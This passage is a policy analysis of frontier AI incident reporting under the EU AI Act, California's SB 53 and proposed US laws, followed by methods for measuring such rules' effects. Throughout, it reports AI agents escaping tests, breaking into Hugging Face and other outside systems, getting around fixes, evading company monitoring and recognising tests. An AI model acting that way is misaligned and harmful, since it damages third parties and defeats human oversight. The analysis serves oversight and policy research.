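The EU case is less clear. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether the attack was reportable depends on two disputed points: whether it caused a kind of harm the Act covers, and whether the Act applies to models in testing.

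Fischer and Presta doubt that the attack did enough harm to qualify as a serious incident, because it caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, which would plainly cover agents running code on another company's servers. But the guidance isn't binding, so a company could argue that the Act itself requires more harm than a breach.

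In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty. This duty, in Article 55, applies to providers of models already on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased prototype.

The remaining agents weaken this argument. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, has been released in Europe, so OpenAI has a duty to report serious incidents involving it. On this view, using a released model in an internal test would not exempt it from the law.

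If the same attack happened again with every agent running on an unreleased prototype, the company would have a much stronger case for reporting nothing, even though Hugging Face would suffer the same harm. Küsters notes that companies run their most demanding tests before release, so the exemption applies just when dangerous behaviour may first appear. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones. He suggests that the Commission could close part of the gap through the Code or new guidance, though non-binding guidance would leave room for dispute.

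Events can also go unreported because no single agent does much harm. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises draft Commission guidance on serious incidents for assuming that one system fails on one occasion. If a hundred agents each placed a small amount of traffic on a hospital's booking system and together brought it down, an investigator who examined each agent separately could conclude that none had caused a serious incident.

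OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident, regardless of whether it was required to. Commission officials said both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them before the first incidents became public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The Code makes reporting easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

But companies do not report everything. Outside researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had done harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the exploitation claims. The AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious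 incident" narrowly.

### Why zero reports would mean little

Companies confirmed several break-ins in 2026, but none clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident. If the state's first yearly report lists no such incidents, it would be a mistake for officials to present this as good news.

Suppose frontier developers have 20 serious escapes from testing in a year, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of causing enough harm to trigger a report. The chance of a year with no reports is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. If the number of escapes tripled to 60, the chance would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent, so a regulator would still see no reports in most years. A law that required companies to report every escape would reveal the increase, provided they detected and reported them all.

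Companies can report only incidents they know about. According to TNW, OpenAI's monitoring did not catch its agents' use of the German wiki, which lasted two months and produced roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found it. A report of zero incidents can therefore also mean that incidents occurred but nobody at the company noticed them.

A report of zero incidents gives some information about severe harm, because developers would struggle to hide an AI accident that killed dozens of people. An empty report would therefore be reasonable evidence that no such accident had occurred, though news coverage would probably have revealed one anyway.

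SB 53 includes a way to reconsider the definition. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update specified terms in the law. If legislators broaden the definition, the Office of Emergency Services should publish counts under both the old and new versions for a few years. Otherwise, a rise from 0 to 30 reports caused by the new definition could be mistaken for a sharp decline in safety.

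### What the Commission has asked the companies

The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Grounds for a fine include supplying incomplete information and refusing to take corrective measures. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

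The Commission began by requesting information from selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and had done so by 9 September, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). It did not name the developers, and it left out some companies because it had already been in close contact with them.

In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Fischer and Presta wrote that the AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient.

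In November the Commission sent both companies more questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists what it wanted to know:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices;
- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports claim.

The first question could reveal more than the reporting duty does, because it can also cover incidents outside the legal definition. But the two companies' answers will be comparable only if the Commission also asks how each searched its logs and how many agent runs it had.

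The last question bears on all future reports, because the recording rate will fall if new models become harder to monitor.

In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies say about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, and call on the Commission to follow its requests with stronger steps if necessary, including model evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

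### The federal position in the United States

The news outlet CNA reported in September 2026 that no US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models before it causes concrete harm. Some existing laws apply to particular consequences. Publicly listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission could also pursue a company that hid known dangers or made false claims about its safeguards.

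An AI agent could escape from a test and enter another company's network without triggering any of these reporting duties. Prosecutors would also struggle to use the main federal hacking law, which requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta argue that no clearly responsible party can be identified when AI systems act by themselves.

Members of Congress have introduced bills to fill the gap. One would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, which would cover many near misses. CNA reports that its sponsor calls it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another, the FRONTIER bill. It combines incident reporting with transparency rules, independent audits and an emergency power, and would override state law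 in three areas. If reporting is one of them, Congress could replace California's system soon after California publishes its first figures, and the new figures might not be comparable with the old ones.

The White House has relied on voluntary promises and pressure. In September, six companies signed an accord that commits them to internal controls and audits. In October, the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure, but there is no common definition of an incident, so two companies could disclose very different things and both claim to have obeyed.

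### GovAI's proposals and what they would cost

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes seven proposals for US states and the EU. The table pairs each proposal with an example of what it might have added in 2026 and a likely drawback. The examples and drawbacks are illustrative and do not come from GovAI.

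| Proposal | What it might have added in 2026 | Likely cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Require reports of near misses | A report that agents had taken over OpenAI's software repository before the attack | Large numbers of trivial reports |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | A clear duty to report the Hugging Face attack | Disclosure of details about unreleased models |
| Investigate sufficiently serious events independently | An inquiry whose scope OpenAI did not choose | Time from a small pool of qualified investigators |
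| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | A way for Hugging Face to contact OpenAI immediately | Technical standards that every developer would have to adopt |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Exact times for each agent's actions | Storage, and risks to users' privacy |
| Pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | Earlier reports from companies that feared lawsuits | Protection for careless companies |
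| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | A check on OpenAI's repairs of early July, which agents soon got around | Details that could help attackers |

Near-miss reports would be most valuable if they arrived before the harm. OpenAI's staff had warnings on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. If a law had required OpenAI to report these warnings, the deadline would have determined whether a report was due before the attack.

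| Deadline | Due date, counting from 27 June | Due date, counting from 5 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 hours, as in New York | 30 June | 8 July |
| 5 days, as in the EU Code for cybersecurity breaches | 2 July | 10 July |
| 15 days, as in California | 12 July | 20 July |

Whichever starting date is used, the two shorter deadlines would have required a report before the attack, but California's would have been too late.

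Even a prompt report might not have stopped the attack. A regulator who received it on 8 July would have had three days to read it, understand OpenAI's network and persuade the company to act. The report would more likely have helped inside OpenAI, where leaders responsible for incidents did not yet know that the agents' message board existed. If a senior manager had needed to sign a report, someone would have had to explain the message board to them.

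How much work near-miss reporting creates depends on how legislators define a near miss. In AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.4 took prohibited or out-of-scope actions in 67 of 475 runs. If each of those runs counted as a reportable near miss, one set of tests on one model would produce 67 reports. Regulators would have to read through many reports of harmless shortcuts to find one about an agent that was about to break into a real company.

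A law could instead require a prompt report when an agent reaches an outside system without permission, or gains enough control over its developer's systems to do so. Developers could report lesser violations as quarterly totals, along with the number of runs so that regulators could calculate a rate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents. It examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries, then discusses the roles of mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A voluntary channel could take unusual cases below the mandatory threshold.

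Even with a sensible threshold, regulators will need people who can understand the reports. The AI Office has added 38 staff, but they oversee companies' compliance with the whole AI Act. Without enough analysts, a reporting duty could do harm if a company assumed the government was assessing a danger when nobody had read its report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, published in 2024, lists government resources as one of the conditions for useful reporting.

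Detailed reports also create security risks. An account of how agents escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and a government database of unrepaired weaknesses would attract hackers. These risks are a good reason to keep technical details confidential until the affected companies have fixed the problem, but not to withhold the number of reports or how long companies took to file them.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A company that reports candidly may give its victims evidence to sue, so its lawyers have reason to delay the report or keep it vague. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that companies could pay a deposit before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

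A broad safe harbour could leave victims worse off. If OpenAI gained immunity by filing a report, Hugging Face might have to pay for damage it did nothing to cause. Under a narrower version, regulators couldn't use a promptly filed report to fine the company, but victims could still sue using other evidence. The protection should also expire after a fixed deadline, as aviation's does. GovAI's suggested pilot programme makes sense because a regulator could see whether reports arrive sooner and contain more detail before making the protection permanent.

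Preserving data would probably help most in evaluating these laws. If developers keep complete logs, investigators can return to them later, as Anthropic did when it found its January break-in. Regulators could also sample the logs of a company that reported nothing and check for incidents it should have reported. The logs would be expensive to store and might contain private conversations, so a law could start with runs in which agents have access to tools or the internet and exclude ordinary chats.

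## Estimating a regime's effect when serious events are rare

A regulator with complete logs would know how often AI agents escape from tests, but not how often they would have escaped without a reporting law. Researchers in other fields estimate what would have happened without a rule by comparing periods, places or firms that differ mainly in whether the rule applied. Their methods work best with many firms and frequent events, but frontier AI has a handful of developers, products sold worldwide and few serious incidents so far.

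### Before and after a rule

The simplest design is to track one measure over time and check whether it changes when the rule takes effect. New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027, so an evaluator could compare how many times per million runs agents enter outside systems without permission in the years before and after. Monthly figures are better than two totals because the evaluator can project the earlier trend forward and check whether the later months depart from it.

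The trend before an AI rule took effect is a poor guide to what would have happened without it. As AI agents become more capable, they get harder tasks and more access, so break-ins per million runs could rise even under a rule that prevents many of them.

Companies may also comply early. Suppose the rate is 40 per million in mid-2026, falls to 20 by December, and settles at 18 in 2027. A comparison that starts in January would measure the law's effect as a fall of only 2. The law may have caused the full fall of 22 if companies were preparing for it, but it caused little of the earlier fall if they tightened their controls because of the attack on Hugging Face.

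Legislators often act after a bad year, and an ordinary year tends to follow a bad one whatever they do. Levine (2012) describes this problem in workplaces in testimony to Congress titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. Injury rates usually fall soon after a spike, so if a serious accident prompts an inspection, the inspection may not have caused the improvement that follows.

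Enforcement can also make a safer industry look more dangerous. In the late 1980s the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. Levine cites this as an example of better records making safety look worse.

Voluntary schemes can look more effective than they are. Members of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but a below-average rate is a condition of joining and staying. Levine imagines that 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and that the methods do nothing. Two years later, some firms will have fewer injuries by chance. Only those firms can join, so the members will all seem to have improved. A "trusted developer" label for AI companies with few incidents would have the same flaw.

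### Places that adopt at different times

If some places adopt a rule years before others, the late adopters give an idea of what would have happened without it. The fifty US states adopted data-breach notification laws at different times between 2003 and 2018. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used data from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent.

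Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, covered a longer period and examined the laws' provisions separately. He used synthetic control, which compares each state that adopts a provision with a weighted average of states without it. The weights make the average follow the same path as the adopting state before adoption. The gap between the two after adoption is the estimated effect.

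| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
| --- | --- |
| Firms must notify a state regulator | About −10% |
| The duty covers breaches of encrypted data | About −10% |
| Basic duty to notify consumers, or a right to sue | About −3% to −5% |
| Firms must notify even if they judge the risk to consumers low | About +5% |

Kesari concludes that the last provision is counterproductive. But it may instead have increased reporting, because his outcome is the number of complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, and someone who gets a breach notice may be more likely to spot a fraud and complain. If so, the true effect of the other provisions could also be better than the estimates in the table.

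An evaluator could try the same design on AI laws, comparing California with states that have no such law. But developers usually release one model everywhere. If a California rule led a company to halve its chatbot's dangerous answers from 20 to 10 per million conversations, Texans would get the same safer chatbot, so the comparison would show no effect.

The design is better suited to rules about local use of AI. A hospital in one state can follow a logging rule that a hospital across the border does not, even if both use the same software.

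### When a change reaches everyone at once

When a change affects everyone to some degree, researchers sometimes look for people or firms it affects less to use as controls. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) studied whether customers punish a retailer that discloses a data breach. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, the largest US home improvement chain. The breach affected all of its stores, so none could serve as an unaffected control. Its main competitor, Lowe's, could not provide controls either, because its stores would gain any customers that Home Depot lost.

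The researchers therefore compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within 3 miles with 114 that did not, because they reasoned that angry customers could easily switch only near a Lowe's. Over 20 weeks of debit card sales, they found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost revenue. They suggest that disclosure laws may be ineffective, since fear of losing customers is supposed to be the main reason firms improve their security.

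That conclusion is too strong. The estimated effect on sales was about zero, but the standard error was 9 per cent, so the data are consistent with a fall of up to about 16 per cent. The estimate for visits is more precise and rules out a fall of more than about 5 per cent. Customers are also only one source of pressure. Kesari's estimates suggest that notifying a regulator matters more than notifying consumers, which would explain how a law could work even if customers did not react.

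Spillovers also complicate comparisons between AI developers. Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure, so its behavior can't show what a developer would have done without that disclosure.

### Firms on either side of a threshold

Many laws apply only to firms above a certain size. Firms just above and just below the threshold should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden difference in their safety records at the threshold is probably an effect of the law. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its most heavily regulated class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. An evaluator could compare models slightly above and slightly below that figure.

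Critics of compute thresholds point out that computing power is a poor proxy for risk. That is a problem for legislators, but it helps evaluators because a threshold that has little to do with risk is more likely to separate otherwise similar models.

Very few models lie close to the threshold, and one company may have trained several of them with the same staff and safeguards. A developer can also choose to stay just below the threshold. If the developers that do so are the ones most anxious to avoid scrutiny, they already differed from those above it before the rules applied. Other developers below the threshold may follow the rules voluntarily, which shrinks the difference between the two groups. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers adapt thresholds as the technology changes. This is sensible, but each change leaves less time to compare companies on either side of the same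 threshold.

Thresholds would be more useful in rules for the many businesses that use AI. If a law on AI in hiring covered employers with at least 50 staff, researchers could compare thousands of firms with 45 to 49 staff and thousands with 50 to 54. The researchers would learn little about the largest employers, which are far above the threshold.

### Randomised inspections

Random selection deals with most of these problems, because chance decides who gets the treatment. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared the change in injuries at 409 inspected firms with the change at 409 firms that the regulator had not inspected. Each control came from the same industry and region as an inspected firm and, where there was a choice, was the closest in number of employees.

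The researchers counted workers' compensation claims rather than the injuries in the logs that firms must keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order firms to fill them, which would make injuries seem to rise after an inspection. An inspection gives firms no new reason to record compensation claims.

Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent relative to the controls. The published 95 per cent intervals appear to be on a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentages, they run from about 2 to 16 per cent for injuries and about 8 to 40 per cent for costs. The researchers found no evidence of lost jobs or sales. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the controls.

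The US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence only "moderate", although Levine calls randomisation the "gold standard". The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its random sample, so they matched controls themselves. Some controls might have been firms that the regulator selected but inspectors never visited. The rating seems fair, although the two groups' injury trends were similar before the inspections, which makes a large hidden difference between them less likely.

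The study estimates the effect of an inspection where safety rules already exist. It does not estimate the effect of the rules, or of the threat of inspection, which might have made the uninspected firms safer too. Similarly, random audits of AI developers could show what audits add to SB 53, but not how much SB 53 reduces harm.

A regulator could easily randomise inspections of employers or hospitals that use AI, but with only ten frontier developers, it would do better to randomise within each company. For example, it could randomly choose half of a company's research teams for surprise audits of their agents' logs. After six months, it would search both halves' logs in the same way and compare how often agents had escaped. Searching only the audited teams' logs would make the audits look harmful, because incidents in the other teams would be missed. The comparison would still understate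 the audits' benefit if a warning to one team led the company to fix systems that all teams share.

### How long the comparison takes

None of these designs provides much information when there are only a few events. If a rule halves the average number of serious incidents from two a year to one, there is still about a 39 per cent chance that the first year under the rule will have at least as many as the last year without it.

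The usual way to plan such a comparison assumes that incidents follow a Poisson distribution, meaning that they occur independently at a constant average rate. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the yearly rates before and after the rule. The number of years needed on each side is approximately

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the standard 5 per cent test of significance. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which is a four-in-five chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With rates of 2 and 1:

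T = 7.84 × 3 ÷ 1² ≈ 24 years

An evaluator would need about 24 years of data before the rule and 24 years after it. With five years on each side, the test would miss a halving of the incident rate about three times in four. These figures also assume that nothing except the rule changes the incident rate, which is unlikely for AI over half a century.

Counting near misses can shorten the wait. If they are 100 times as common as serious events and also halve, from 200 a year to 100, the formula gives 7.84 × 300 ÷ 100² years, or about three months on each side. But most rules probably have a smaller effect, and the next table shows how much more data is needed as the effect shrinks.

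| True fall | Incidents expected before the rule | Years on each side, at 2 incidents a year | Time on each side, at 200 near misses a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 47 | 24 | 3 months |
| 20% | 353 | 176 | 1 year 9 months |
| 10% | 1,490 | 745 | 7 years 5 months |

Workplace inspections in California reduced injuries by roughly 10 per cent. To detect an effect of that size on AI near misses, an evaluator would need more than seven years of data from before the regime began and more than seven years from after.

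Estimating the effect also takes longer when events come in batches, as some did in AISI's tests. If near misses always came in groups of ten, the three months would become more than two years.

Near misses also help only if they fall in the same proportion as serious incidents, and aviation's accident triangle gives little reason to expect that. A rule might make developers block thousands of clumsy attempts by models to reach the internet but do nothing to prevent the rare, skilled escape. Near misses would then halve within months, while the danger would stay almost the same. To check for this, an evaluator could sort near misses by how many safeguards had failed and see whether those with only one safeguard left had become less common.

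A law that makes companies record a larger share of their near misses can hide a fall in the number that occur, and extra years of data cannot fix this.

### Building a baseline before the rule applies

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by preparing before a rule takes effect. Definitions have to stay fixed so that counts can be compared over time. Sidhu and colleagues warn, however, that categories based on technology go out of date, and that a scheme from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". A regulator can keep the old categories for comparison and add new ones beside them. It should also decide in advance whether a hundred agents making the same mistake count as one event or a hundred.

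Developers would have to log exposure as well as incidents. For agents, that means recording how many runs each model made each month and how many of those runs included access to tools or the internet.

Testers would have to run the same tests on old and new models to separate changes in the models from changes in the tests. Suppose a 2026 model breaks the rules of a test in 8 per cent of runs, and its 2027 successor breaks them in 2 per cent under tighter test conditions. If the old model breaks them in 5 per cent of runs under the new conditions, half of the six-point fall is due to the change in the test and half to the change in the model. Testers can make this comparison only if developers keep retired models available.

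All of this should start well before the rule applies, and ideally before companies begin preparing for it. For the New York and Illinois laws, the baseline has to come from 2026 or earlier, and 2026 was unusual because several companies changed their monitoring partway through the year. Old logs could partly make up for a late start. Anthropic has already found past break-ins in its stored transcripts, and a regulator could ask every developer to search its 2025 and 2026 logs using one agreed method. Ordering developers to preserve those logs is therefore more urgent than agreeing on how to analyse them, because nobody can recover logs once they are deleted.

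The World Internet Conference finds that most of the 24 countries it assessed are relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance.

### A small set of indicators

The table lists one or two possible measures for each link between a rule and harm, using AI agents as the example. Each measure has a bias that another can help detect.

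| Link | Indicator | Who holds the data | Main bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | Share of agent runs by developers that the rule covers | Developers | Companies decide whether they are covered |
| Compliance | Share of duties met in a random sample of inspections | Regulator | Inspectors may see only documents |
| Behaviour | Share of serious alerts that led staff to pause the activity | Developers | Staff can label an alert as minor |
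| Risk | Failure rate on a fixed test, for old and new models | Government or independent testers | Models may recognise the test |
| Risk | Unauthorised entries to outside systems, per million runs with internet access | Developers | Better monitoring finds more |
| Recording | Share of staged break-ins that staff detect | Independent testers | Staged break-ins may be easier to spot than real ones |
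| Harm | Losses and injuries involving agents, per million runs | Insurers, hospitals and victims | Few events, and victims may not know an agent was involved |

A developer can use the share of staged break-ins it detects to correct its count of unauthorised entries for those it missed. Suppose it records 12 entries per million runs and detects 40 per cent of staged break-ins. The true rate is then about 30 per million. A year later it records 18 and detects 90 per cent, so the true rate has fallen to about 20 even though the recorded rate has risen. This correction works only if staff detect real break-ins about as often as staged ones.

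Harm data should come from a source that the rule does not affect, as the compensation claims did in California. Insurance claims may be the closest equivalent for AI agents, if insurers record whether an agent was involved.

### Whether policy should wait for the evidence

Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy became common in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, the Californian bill that preceded SB 53 and was vetoed by Governor Newsom. The news outlet Transformer observed that many of those making the calls were critics of the bill who doubted that AI could pose catastrophic risks. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an influential paper by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argued that the risks addressed by "highly committal" policy should meet a high evidentiary standard.

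Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell responded in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that waiting is not neutral, because the available evidence leans towards familiar, easily measured harms and companies control much of it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more proof to delay regulation.

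A clean record can mislead even when nobody hides anything. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. By the reasoning used for driverless miles without a death, nine successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent per launch.

Casper and his co-authors base their argument on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. They list fifteen, including incident reporting, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their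 count, the EU was the only one of seven jurisdictions that, in February 2025, required developers to report on their systems' use and effects after release.

The two camps have since moved closer. Bommasani and colleagues, in their 2025 report for California, say the science of AI is too immature for policymakers to rely on randomised trials as medicine does, and they recommend policies that generate evidence. Their emphasis still differs from that of Casper and colleagues, but a reporting law such as SB 53 fits both positions. The harder cases are substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing models above a certain level of danger.

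Casper and colleagues dismiss the downsides of process rules too quickly when they call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" next to the dangers of AI. Kesari estimates that one process rule, a requirement to notify people of low-risk breaches, raised identity theft reports by about 5 per cent. Even if that rise reflects more complaints rather than more theft, it is a reason to test process rules instead of assuming they are harmless. Legislators could phase in a logging rule for hospitals or employers in random order, and compare those that start early with those still waiting.

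No such test is possible for the worst outcomes. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and might prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points, say from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. By the same formula, confirming that fall by counting disasters would take about 39,000 years of data on each side of the comparison. A legislature that waits for such proof has in practice decided against the rule. To decide sooner, it would have to rely on tests of the safeguards, near misses and how similar rules have worked elsewhere. It should also consider how easily it could repeal a rule that turned out to be useless.
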